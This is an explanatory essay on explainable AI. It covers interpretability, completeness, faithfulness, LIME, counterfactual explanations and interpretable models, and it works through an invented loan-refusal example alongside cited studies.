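# Interpretable and complete explanations of AI systems, and why explanations often fail to predict behaviour

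## What makes an explanation interpretable, and what makes it complete

An explanation of an AI system describes how the system gets from an input to an output. Banks, courts and hospitals now use systems whose workings nobody can follow by reading them, and researchers in explainable AI try to explain them. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, proposed judging an explanation by its interpretability, roughly whether a person can understand it, and its completeness, roughly how far it lets someone anticipate what the system will do. It also claimed that the two are hard to achieve together. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020), a review of 64 papers, later identified this "completeness vs interpretability dilemma" as one of four debates running through them.

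### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. She earns 30,000 a year, owes 14,000 and started her job eight months ago. The bank's model, a program that engineers fitted to the records of past borrowers, estimated a 0.35 chance that she would repay, and the bank requires at least 0.5. She asks why she was refused. A clerk could answer, "Your debts are too high for your income," or hand her a printout of every number in the model and the order in which the program multiplies and adds them.

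If the model were a neural network, the printout would be long. A neural network is a program made of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights, along with a few other numbers, until the network's outputs fit the old records. These learned numbers are the network's parameters. A lending network might have thousands or millions of them.

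Such a network is a black box, which Rudin (2018) defines in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* as a system whose route from input to output is secret or too complex for a person to follow. The distinction matters because the printout removes the secrecy but doesn't make the network any less complex.

The clerk's sentence is a local explanation, which covers a single decision and perhaps very similar inputs. The printout is a global explanation, which covers every applicant the bank could have. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, also use a rejected loan as an example of a local explanation. They suggest that people want local explanations when they need a justification for one decision, and global ones when they want scientific understanding or are looking for bias.

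### The two definitions

Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation interpretable when it describes what goes on inside a system in terms that people can understand. Whether it succeeds depends on the reader's cognition, knowledge and biases, so the description has to be simple enough for that reader and use vocabulary that is meaningful to them. An explanation is therefore interpretable only relative to a particular reader. An engineer at the bank might learn something from a few pages of the printout, while the applicant would learn nothing.

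The goal of completeness is to describe the system's operation accurately, and an explanation is more complete the more situations there are in which it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour. For a self-contained program such as a neural network, a perfectly complete explanation always exists. It consists of all the mathematical operations and all the parameters, which is to say, the printout. ("Self-contained" matters here. If the bank's program also fetches a score from a credit bureau, which computes it by rules of its own, the printout covers only the bank's share of the decision.)

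Gilpin and colleagues then argue that people need more than interpretability to trust a black box. They need explainability, which requires an explanation to be complete as well as interpretable, so that people can use it to answer relevant questions and it can stand up to an audit. In this usage, every explainable model is interpretable, but the reverse is not always true. The clerk's sentence shows why someone might want the stronger standard, since an auditor could not learn from it whether the bank would have lent to a man with the same debts.

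The survey's central claim is that the most accurate explanations are not *easily* interpretable to people, and that the most interpretable descriptions *often* lack predictive power. The italicized qualifiers matter because the claim is about difficulty, not impossibility, and covers only the two extremes. It doesn't rule out a good explanation somewhere in the middle. The survey presents the claim as a general observation, without measurements.

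### How an accurate explanation can fail to predict

An accurate explanation doesn't necessarily help people anticipate what a system will do, though the definition of completeness starts with accuracy and ends with anticipation as if it did. Even if the clerk's sentence is perfectly accurate, and debt lowered this applicant's score more than anything else, a stranger who is given that sentence and the next applicant's file will hardly be better at guessing what the bank's model will output than they were without the sentence.

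One problem is that the sentence is true of only one decision. The next applicant may have the same income, the same debts and twelve years in one job, and the network may well output 0.6 for him. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that estimates diabetes risk, where an explanation for one patient might rank glucose first, and suggests a disclaimer that glucose need not be the most important factor for anybody else. In another of its examples, location matters most to a model's house prices in general, while size matters more for one particular home. Both statements are accurate, but someone who knew only the one about the particular home would misjudge most of the others.

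An accurate explanation can be incomplete even about the decision it explains. Xuan and colleagues list what three common kinds of explanation convey and what each leaves unspecified. A feature attribution gives each input feature (debt, income, time in the job) a number for its contribution to one output. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, which people use to ask what the system would have done. A proxy model is a simpler model that people build to imitate the complex one and study in its place. Here is that list applied to the refused loan, with invented figures.

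| Kind of explanation | What the applicant would receive | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Debt −0.20, short time in the job −0.10, income +0.05 | How the features interact, and how much each matters across all applicants |
| Counterfactual | With debts of 9,000 she would have got the loan | What the same change would do for anyone else |
| Rules from a proxy model | The bank refuses people who owe more than 40% of their income | How closely the rules match the network |

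Incomplete explanations can mislead because people fill in the gaps. Xuan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart-attack risk. If an attribution ranks cholesterol as the most important factor, a patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough, which may be wrong if the model's output depends on several factors in combination. A counterfactual for the same patient might be somewhat lower blood pressure together with more frequent exercise. A patient who saw only that might wrongly conclude that blood pressure and exercise matter most, when cholesterol is still the largest contributor. Xuan and colleagues cite an earlier user study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), as finding that lay people often infer the importance of individual features from counterfactuals, which don't contain that information.

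Rudin gives a more extreme example from image recognition. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's output, but it doesn't show what the network computed from those parts. She prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A reader could not tell from the maps which label the network would give.

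The printout has the opposite defect. It is complete, but too large to use. Gilpin and colleagues report that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 5 × 10⁷ learned parameters and performs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify a single image. At one operation a second, a person working through the complete explanation would need more than three hundred years to predict one output. A computer could do it quickly, but only by running the network again, which means observing the system's behaviour rather than predicting it.

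Whether the printout has predictive power depends on who is reading it. Gilpin and colleagues call it perfectly complete, so completeness in their sense must concern what an explanation makes possible in principle, while the reader's limits fall under interpretability. Researchers test what a reader can actually do with an explanation by measuring simulatability, which is how accurately an observer can predict the system's outputs, usually with the explanation and again without it. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two such tests. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and have to give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and have to find a change to the input that would produce a different one. The applicant who wants to know what to fix before she applies again faces the second task.

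### Truth and coverage

"Completeness", as Gilpin and colleagues define it, joins two things that can come apart. An explanation should be true of the system, and it should cover a lot of the system. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, had already separated them, borrowing two words from formal logic. Soundness, or "nothing but the truth", is the extent to which each component of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system. Completeness, or "the whole truth", is the extent to which the explanation describes all of it. (Their "completeness" is therefore only half of Gilpin and colleagues'. "Coverage" is a safer word for it.)

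A designer can lower an explanation's soundness by describing a simpler model than the one the system uses, or lower its coverage by explaining only some of what the system does. At the bank, the rule "we refuse people who owe more than 40% of their income" covers every applicant, but it is unsound if the network combines debt with a dozen other features. The clerk's sentence about debt is sound but covers very little. The unsound rule may well be more useful for predicting what happens to the next applicant. Proxy models are attractive because an explanation can gain predictive power by giving up some soundness.

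Kulesza and colleagues tested this on 17 people with no background in computer science. Each participant listened to up to eight songs that a recommender had picked for them, read explanations on paper, and said after each song why they thought the system had chosen it. The recommender chose songs using a hundred decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no tests. To reduce soundness, the researchers explained the choice with one tree, or with a tree that tested a single feature such as loudness. To reduce coverage, they showed fewer of the 15 listeners whose tastes the system had matched to the participant's, and left out some kinds of information, such as the overview of the process.

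Kulesza and colleagues scored each participant's understanding by counting correct statements about the recommender and subtracting incorrect ones. People who got sound explanations with high coverage had three of the four highest scores, while people who got sound explanations with low coverage scored about as low as anyone. The researchers concluded that coverage matters more than soundness. The evidence is only suggestive, because each group had four or five people. The scores also measured what people could say about the system, not whether they could predict its next song.

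Participants also answered separate questions about whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important. The two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average, on a 21-point scale. Participants given explanations with low soundness and high completeness rated them as slightly *more* sound than complete, when the reverse was true. The three lowest trust scores came from this group, so they had noticed that something was wrong, but they could not tell what.

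### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

If readers have trouble telling an untrue explanation from an incomplete one, their approval is weak evidence that an explanation is good. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) bases its argument on this point. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation seems to people. An explanation can have either of these properties without the other.

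If the bank added a second program to write refusal letters, and trained it on thousands of letters by human loan officers, its letters would sound right because they would mention debts, income and gaps in employment. But the training would reward only resemblance to the officers' letters, so the reasons given might have nothing to do with the lending network's calculations. Jacovi and Goldberg use text generators of this kind as their example of explanations that are highly plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

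Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that explanations can improve users' performance without being faithful. For example, they imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false.

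Gilpin and colleagues share this worry and repeat Herman's warning that human judges are strongly biased towards simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on them may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They also call it fundamentally unethical to present a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. They propose offering fuller descriptions alongside the simple ones, and judging a method along the whole curve from the simplest description to the fullest.

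Faithfulness also differs from fidelity, which is how closely the outputs of a proxy or an explanation match those of the system it explains, over a stated set of inputs. A proxy can have high fidelity and still be quite unfaithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has worked with, age and criminal history both correlate with race, so a proxy that predicts arrest for black people could match most of the model's outputs. It would still be a false account of what the model computes, and its errors would be systematic. For example, the proxy and the model would probably give different predictions for a fifty-year-old black defendant with no criminal record, because his age and record don't fit the correlation. High fidelity is a reason to trust a proxy on inputs like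 those it was tested on, but for other inputs one would want to know that it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" because they don't expect anyone to achieve one. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or regions of input.

### Other meanings of the same words

"Completeness" has two further uses in this literature, and neither is about how well an explanation describes a system.

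Doshi-Velez and Kim use *incompleteness* to mean a gap in the statement of the problem. A bank may want its lending model to be fair but be unable to write down everything it means by fair in a form a computer can use. The engineers then train the model on an objective that leaves out part of fairness, and people need explanations to see the effects of the omission. This incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but nobody can quantify the part of fairness that the bank left out. Whether the problem is completely specified is also independent of whether the model is completely explained. The bank could explain its model completely by publishing every parameter, and the problem would be no better specified. The two senses are easy to confuse, and Gerlings and colleagues move from one to the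 other in their passage on the completeness dilemma without noting the change.

The other use belongs to feature attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, list "completeness" among the conditions that an attribution method should meet. Write F(x) for the model's output on the input at hand, and F(x′) for its output on a reference input, which they call the baseline. The attributions a₁ to aₙ, one for each feature, must then satisfy

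a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

In the invented loan example, if the reference applicant scores 0.60, the difference between the two outputs is 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25. The three attributions also sum to −0.20 − 0.10 + 0.05 = −0.25, so they meet the condition. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a sanity check that the method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", which seems about right. It guarantees that the attributions account for the whole difference between one score and one reference score. But two methods can both meet it and divide the same score differently, and it doesn't help anyone predict the next applicant's score. An attribution can therefore be "complete" in this sense and very incomplete in the sense of Gilpin and colleagues, which is why "sum-to-output property" is a less misleading name.

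The meaning of "interpretability" is no more settled. Jacovi and Goldberg use it interchangeably with "explainability". Rudin keeps "interpretable" for models whose form is restricted so that people can use them directly, and "explanation", in its usual sense, for a second model that imitates a black box. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski (2021) says that an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation conveys what the output means to someone with a decision to make. His example is a rejected application to rent a home. The explanation is a formula with its coefficients, which gives a result below the threshold when applied to the applicant's details. The interpretation is that she looks like a risk because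 she has no rental history, and that she could do something about it by building one up. His "explanation" resembles the bank's printout and his "interpretation" the clerk's sentence, but his "interpretation" also includes the reader's goals and values, which Gilpin and colleagues' definitions leave out.

Interpretability here means how well the intended reader can understand a description of a system. Completeness means how far an explanation describes the system's operation accurately enough for people to anticipate its behaviour across situations. When these two parts of completeness need to be distinguished, "soundness" refers to the explanation's accuracy and "coverage" to the range of situations it accounts for. "Explanation" covers anything from the clerk's sentence to the printout, whether or not it is faithful or convincing, and "explainability" appears only where a source uses the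 word.

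## The case for simplified explanations of a complex model

A bank can keep its neural network unchanged and give people a simpler description of it. This response to the tension between interpretability and completeness requires little of the bank and fits the way people ordinarily explain things. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her is not asking for a full record of the network's calculations. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) cites a review of the social sciences in which Miller found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are good at picking one or two causes out of a very large number.

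### Explanations at several levels of detail

Gilpin and colleagues propose making fuller descriptions available alongside simple ones. A bank that did this might offer the applicant a sentence, her financial adviser a page and an auditor something much longer. Anyone who found the short version inadequate could then read a longer one that was more complete but less interpretable.

Gilpin and colleagues also want researchers to judge a method by its whole curve, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a lender's program takes an applicant's debt ratio x (what she owes divided by what she earns in a year) and computes her risk of default as x². This formula is simple enough that we can check every simplified version against it. A method explains the program with straight-line rules such as "risk equals the debt ratio minus 0.125". With a single rule for all ratios between 0 and 1, the largest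 error is 0.125 at best. With one rule for ratios below 0.5 and another for ratios above it, the largest error falls to about 0.03, and with four rules to about 0.008. A rival method might do worse with one rule and better with four, so someone who compared the two methods only at one rule would choose the wrong one for the auditor.

Proxy models suit this kind of comparison because researchers can measure a proxy's fidelity and count its rules or weights to measure its complexity. For example, Gilpin and colleagues describe DeepRED, which turns a neural network into a decision tree. The trees match the network closely but can be large, so they are near the complete end of the curve.

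Gilpin and colleagues find four kinds of evaluation in the literature. One is to compare a proxy's outputs with the original model's. Some explanations have no outputs to compare, so researchers test them on a substitute task. To check a saliency map, for example, they can cover each part of a picture in turn and see whether the map highlights the parts that change the network's output most when covered. Researchers can also build a model with a known bias and check whether the explanation reveals it. Finally, they can ask people whether an explanation seems reasonable, or have them use it to predict what the model will do.

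An explanation can do badly on one of these and well on another. The single rule with errors of up to 0.125 estimates individual risk poorly, but it shows that the program penalizes debt. If the program penalized race, an equally crude rule might be enough for an auditor to detect it.

### How LIME builds a proxy for one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made the problem easier by explaining one decision at a time. Their method, LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single input. The linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning that it works on any kind of model, because it uses only the black box's outputs.

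One example in the LIME paper is a program that sorts messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain the program's output for one message, LIME makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes random words from each. It runs the program on every copy and records the probability of "atheism". It then gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a linear model to the weighted results using at most a set number of words, say six. The user sees those six words, each with a number for how much its presence raises or lowers the probability. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of the picture instead of deleting words.

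In symbols, the explanation ξ(x) is the model g, out of a family G, that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here x is the input and f is the black box, so f(x) is the output that needs explaining. G is a family of simple models, such as all linear models, and g is one of them. πₓ measures how close a changed copy of x is to the original. L is the local error, or how badly g reproduces f's outputs in the neighbourhood that πₓ defines. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, for example the number of words it uses.

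For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues compute the local error as

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is a changed copy and z′ is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros, one for each word that is present and zero for each that is missing. The formula takes the gap between the black box's output and the proxy's, squares it, multiplies it by the weight of the copy and adds up the results for all the copies. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. If σ is 0.2, a copy at a distance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.78, and a copy at a distance of 0.4 gets 0.02. (Ribeiro and colleagues call L a measure of unfaithfulness. Since it compares only outputs, what it captures is a lack of fidelity.)

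Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of LIME with a length limit, K, that somebody chooses in advance. They set Ω to zero for any proxy with at most K words and to infinity for anything longer, so a longer proxy is ruled out however accurate it is. With a more gradual Ω, minimising the sum of L and Ω could favour a longer proxy if it were accurate enough. Whoever chooses K also chooses the point on Gilpin and colleagues' curve. A bank could show more of the curve by running LIME with K set to 2, 5 and 20 and publishing the local error for each.

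### What people have learned from LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models they had trained to use no more than ten features for any input, so they knew which features were important. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. But people could have understood these models without help, so the result is weaker evidence about large neural networks.

The message sorter, a more realistic case, classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. But the words that LIME picked out for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When the researchers ran the sorter on web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy dropped to 57.3%. They also trained a second version after removing many such words from the training data.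 It did worse than the first on held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, were good at picking the version that did better on the web pages after seeing explanations of a few messages. Anyone choosing by accuracy on held-out messages would have picked the other version.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to label animals in snow as wolves. They showed ten of its classifications, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned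 snow. No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, but probably not most of it.

These two results are probably the best evidence for simplified explanations. A handful of words or patches helped people find a serious fault they would otherwise have missed. Neither experiment measured whether people could predict the model's next output.

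### Where a local proxy stops working

The lender's program shows why prediction is harder. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25. The straight line that best matches the curve at that point is its tangent, x − 0.25, which adds 0.1 to the risk for every extra 0.1 of debt ratio. At a ratio of 0.6, the line gives 0.35 and the program gives 0.36. At 0.9, the line gives 0.65 and the program gives 0.81. For ratios below 0.25, the line gives a negative risk, which is impossible. The error is always (x − 0.5)², so it stays within 0.01 for ratios between 0.4 and 0.6 and grows quickly outside that range.

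LIME's weighted fit only approximates this tangent. It fits a line to points across a neighbourhood, so the line that minimises the overall error can be wrong at the input itself. For example, if all ratios between 0.2 and 0.8 counted equally, the best line would be x − 0.22, which gives the applicant a risk of 0.28 instead of the true 0.25.

A more basic problem is also that LIME works with features that can be present or absent, such as words, and a debt ratio is never absent. Mittelstadt and colleagues make this point about salaries. A lending model can evaluate only people who have a valid salary, so measuring how much a salary matters means comparing it with a different one, and it is unclear which to choose. In the lender's case, comparing a debt ratio of 0.5 with one of 0.4 attributes 0.09 of the risk to debt, while comparing it with 0.2 attributes 0.21. Images have the same problem.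 If the procedure greys out patches, those that are already grey will seem to have no effect on the output. If it blurs them, colour will seem irrelevant and only fine texture will seem to matter.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe a three-way trade-off between how accurate a proxy is, how easy it is to understand and how large a region it covers. They compare it to answering a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short drive, but on a longer one a road that starts out northwards may double back. They also draw a wavy curve with one input and fit straight lines to it around the same point, over narrower and wider ranges. Some of the lines slope upwards and others downwards, so two people asking about the same decision could get opposite advice. One line gives a score of −10 where the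 true score is 91.5. Wachter and colleagues invented the curve, so it shows only that such reversals are possible.

LIME's explanations can also vary by chance because it deletes words at random. A second run on the same message will use different altered copies and may produce a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weights made the method fairly robust to this variation, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the random sampling among several sources of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook.

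### The nearest change that would have worked

A bank can avoid these errors by giving the applicant a second input and the network's output for it, instead of approximating the network. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a letter informing an applicant that the bank refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that he would have got it with an income of £45,000.

They find such counterfactuals by running a familiar procedure in a new direction. When engineers train a network, they hold the records fixed and adjust the weights until the outputs fit. To find a counterfactual, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output reaches a target. The search looks for the input c that minimizes

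λ · (f(c) − T)² + d(x, c),

where x stands for the applicant's real details, f(c) is the network's output for the changed details and T is the target, which is 0.5 at the bank that refused the woman her loan. The distance d(x, c) keeps the changed details close to the real ones. The number λ sets how heavily a missed target counts, and the engineers raise it step by step until the output is close enough to T.

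The result depends on what "close" means. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies (its median distance from the median) and adding up the results. Suppose that debts typically vary by 4,000 and time in a job by 20 months. Cutting the woman's debts from 14,000 to 9,000 would be a distance of 5,000/4,000 = 1.25, and staying in her job for another 30 months would be 30/20 = 1.5. Assuming that either change would get her the loan, the search returns the cut in debts because its distance is smaller. This measure also tends to favour changing only one or two features, which keeps the letter short.

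A poor choice of distance can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. The data coded white students as 0 and black students as 1, and with an ordinary distance the search returned races such as 0.3. When they allowed only 0 and 1 for race, it returned an earlier grade average of −1.6. The weighted distance fixed this and made the results readable. For example, one black student would have got an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28.

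An auditor could use that result as evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But none of the white students' counterfactuals changed their race, so someone who saw only those might have wrongly concluded that race made no difference. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference, because a counterfactual covers only some of the facts an output depends on.

A counterfactual is useful to an applicant because it is exact. Suppose the lender with the x² program accepts risks of up to 0.16. Going by the tangent, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 needs to reduce it to 0.41, but the program would then compute a risk of 0.168 and the lender would refuse her again. A counterfactual search runs the program itself and returns 0.40. She also learns which of her details to check for mistakes if she wants to contest the decision.

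A counterfactual is perfectly sound but covers only two inputs. The woman who owes 14,000 wouldn't learn from hers whether 10,000 would have been nearly enough or whether a higher income would have worked as well. She also might not be able to make the change it describes. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Changing one feature can also change another. If she changed employers to get a higher income, she would lose her eight months in her present job. The bank may also have replaced its model by the time she applies again, although Wachter and colleagues suggest that it could promise by contract to honour the counterfactual for a certain period.

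The search doesn't use any information about causes either. Another of their networks scored the risk of diabetes, and one woman's counterfactual was that her score would be 0.51 if her serum insulin level were 154.3. This describes only the network's score, and it would be a mistake to read it as medical advice.

### Whether science offers a defence

Unlike a counterfactual, a proxy is false in places. Critics such as Rudin, who would rather replace the black box with a model that people can read, conclude that a proxy doesn't really explain the black box. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection. In his reconstruction, the objection is that a proxy computes a different function from the black box and doesn't always match its outputs, and that anything with those two defects probably can't give people significant understanding.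 Fleisher accepts that proxies have both defects (a proxy that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box redundant), but he denies that the defects rule out understanding, because respectable scientific models have them too.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature. The model behind it treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, and physicists have a more accurate equation that allows for interactions between molecules. Still, a student who learns the simple law understands gases better than she did before. Biologists use an even less realistic model to explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, one that assumes the population is infinite and reproduces asexually.

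Fleisher argues that false assumptions, including LIME's, help in three ways. First, they make a model simple enough to follow, and people could work out LIME's linear formula with pen and paper. Second, they show what makes no difference. The gas law does this by setting the interactions between molecules to zero, and LIME does it by greying out the unimportant parts of a picture. Third, they leave out real influences so that people can concentrate on one pattern. LIME gives little weight to large changes in the input, which Fleisher thinks is useful to loan applicants because they are more likely to manage small changes than large ones.

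This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a false description can never give understanding. But Fleisher also remarks that the limits of the gas law are "well-understood", and he gives this too little weight. People who use the gas law know roughly when it will fail, whereas an applicant with a list of six weighted features doesn't know how large a change would make the list wrong. Flagging also works less well for her, because it depends on a competent user who sees at once that the zero is a deliberate fiction. If an explanation leaves out how long she has been in her job, she can't tell whether that made no difference, made a small difference or would make a large one if she stayed for ten years.

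Mittelstadt and colleagues had already compared proxies to scientific models, and they meant it as a warning. Engineers use Newtonian physics every day and know that it breaks down at very large and very small scales. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Hesse between the properties of a model that match the real thing, those that don't, and those that might or might not. To trust a proxy, a person needs to know which are which. But in 2018, they wrote, researchers in explainable AI generally avoided testing their approximations or working out where they held. (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter are also the people who proposed counterfactual explanations, so they have an alternative to promote.)

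*SIDEs* (2024) describes an idealization that went wrong. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption didn't last, because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. The gas law also contains falsehoods, but the false assumption in the Dutch model was a problem because people wanted to use the model to decide who was responsible for the pollution, and the assumption changed the answer. An explanation of a refused loan is more like the pollution model than the gas law, because it also apportions responsibility between factors, such as the applicant's debts and her short time in the job.

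Fleisher concedes that many current uses of proxies may be poorly supported. For example, LIME and SHAP, another feature attribution method, can identify different features as most important for the same output. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents a proxy from giving understanding. That seems right. A bank can also find a proxy's limits more easily than a physicist can find those of a gas law, because it can run its network on a million invented applicants and record where the proxy goes wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if a black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear explanation that fits it. They added that one can estimate the fit from the sampled copies and show the estimate to the user. An applicant couldn't learn from a single figure where her explanation fails, but she could at least learn whether it fits very badly.

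*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a more modest claim, about models in science. If a model is reliable, a faithful description of it supplies the features the model uses and the probabilistic connections among them. The paper argues that this is enough for a weak form of understanding, which people can have without an actual explanation. Even this requires a faithful description, and an untested proxy may not be one.

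### Describing and persuading

Proxies need separate testing, because asking people whether they like an explanation can make the problem worse. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation has the highest fidelity possible for its form, such as a decision tree with no more than ten levels. A persuasive explanation gives up some fidelity to suit the reader's knowledge, expectations or preferences. This needn't imply bad intentions. Herman counts simplification itself as persuasive, because how simple an explanation should be depends on who will read it. By these definitions, LIME is partly descriptive, because it looks for the best fit that six words allow, and partly persuasive, because the researchers chose that limit to suit readers.

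Herman worries about researchers scoring explanations by how people respond to them. People understand and trust a model more readily if it matches what they already expect. An applicant who is convinced that banks care only about income may well prefer an explanation that features income, even if the network relied mainly on her debts. Past a certain point, explanations score higher by agreeing with a mistaken reader at the expense of accuracy about the model. Researchers then publish the methods with the best scores, and others imitate them, so over time the field could become better at persuading people without anyone intending it. Herman's paper is a position paper with no experiment, so how far this has happened is an open question.

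One of Herman's remedies is to produce explanations in two steps. Researchers would first make the most accurate explanation they could in the chosen form, however long, and measure its fidelity without involving any readers. They would adapt it for readers only after that. For example, they might grow a decision tree with forty levels and then cut off everything below the tenth. They would still have the full tree, so anyone could measure how much fidelity was lost. This fits well with Gilpin and colleagues' proposal, because the two trees are two points on the curve.

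Neither tree by itself would satisfy Gilpin and colleagues' condition that users must be able to understand a simplification's limitations, and adding a disclaimer in small print wouldn't be enough. They consider it even worse to break this condition with an explanation optimized to hide undesirable features of the system. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise want the people affected by a decision to know what region an approximation covers and why that region was chosen. But Wachter and colleagues observed in 2017 that researchers had yet to study how to convey such limits to lay people.

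The lender with the x² program could state in one sentence of its letter that each extra 0.1 of debt ratio adds about 0.1 to the risk, and that this is accurate to within 0.01 for ratios between 0.4 and 0.6. An applicant who planned to lower her ratio to 0.2 would see that the rule didn't cover her plan and could ask for a new calculation. But a real lending network may use dozens of features, so the region in which a proxy holds would have dozens of dimensions, and describing it to an applicant might be nearly as hard as describing the network.

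## The case for models simple enough to explain themselves

Rudin argues that people should use short, readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. A bank that lends with such a model doesn't need a proxy to explain it, so it doesn't have to work out where the proxy fails. If the whole model fits on an index card, the applicant can read it, and the explanation is both interpretable and complete. Whether banks and courts should take this advice depends on how much accuracy they would lose by giving up black boxes, and on how bad simplified explanations of black boxes are.

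### Why a short explanation must be wrong somewhere

If an explanation matched a bank's black box for every possible applicant, the bank could use the explanation to make lending decisions and delete the black box. Rudin concludes that if anyone still needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. In her example, an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She argues that because users can't know whether their own explanation is one of the wrong ones, they can't trust the explanation or the black box.

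A huge network and a one-line formula can compute the same function, although only the formula is readable. This supports Rudin's argument, because anyone who found the formula would have no reason to keep the network.

Rudin concludes more from the 90% figure than it supports. If 10,000 people apply for loans, the explanation gives the wrong outcome for about 1,000 of them. The bank can identify these by running both the explanation and the black box on each file, and withhold the explanations that disagree. This doesn't tell the bank whether the other 9,000 explanations give the right reasons, since a proxy can reach the same output from different features. It also doesn't help someone predict a decision the bank hasn't made yet, because there is no output to compare. So the argument is strongest against using a proxy for prediction. The step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting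 the black box is weaker, because a bank may have other grounds for trusting its model, such as years of repayment records.

Rudin's argument that a perfectly accurate explanation would make the model redundant doesn't apply to most local explanations, because an explanation of one decision can be perfectly accurate without reproducing the whole model. A counterfactual, for example, is exactly true of two inputs. Rudin describes a lending model that refuses anyone with a short credit history and at least one bad account, anyone with four or more bad accounts, and anyone with both a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts. Such a model might contain hundreds of conditions, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that she met. That condition fully explains her refusal and the refusal of everyone else who meets it. A proxy such as LIME's straight line is a weaker explanation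 because it is only an approximation.

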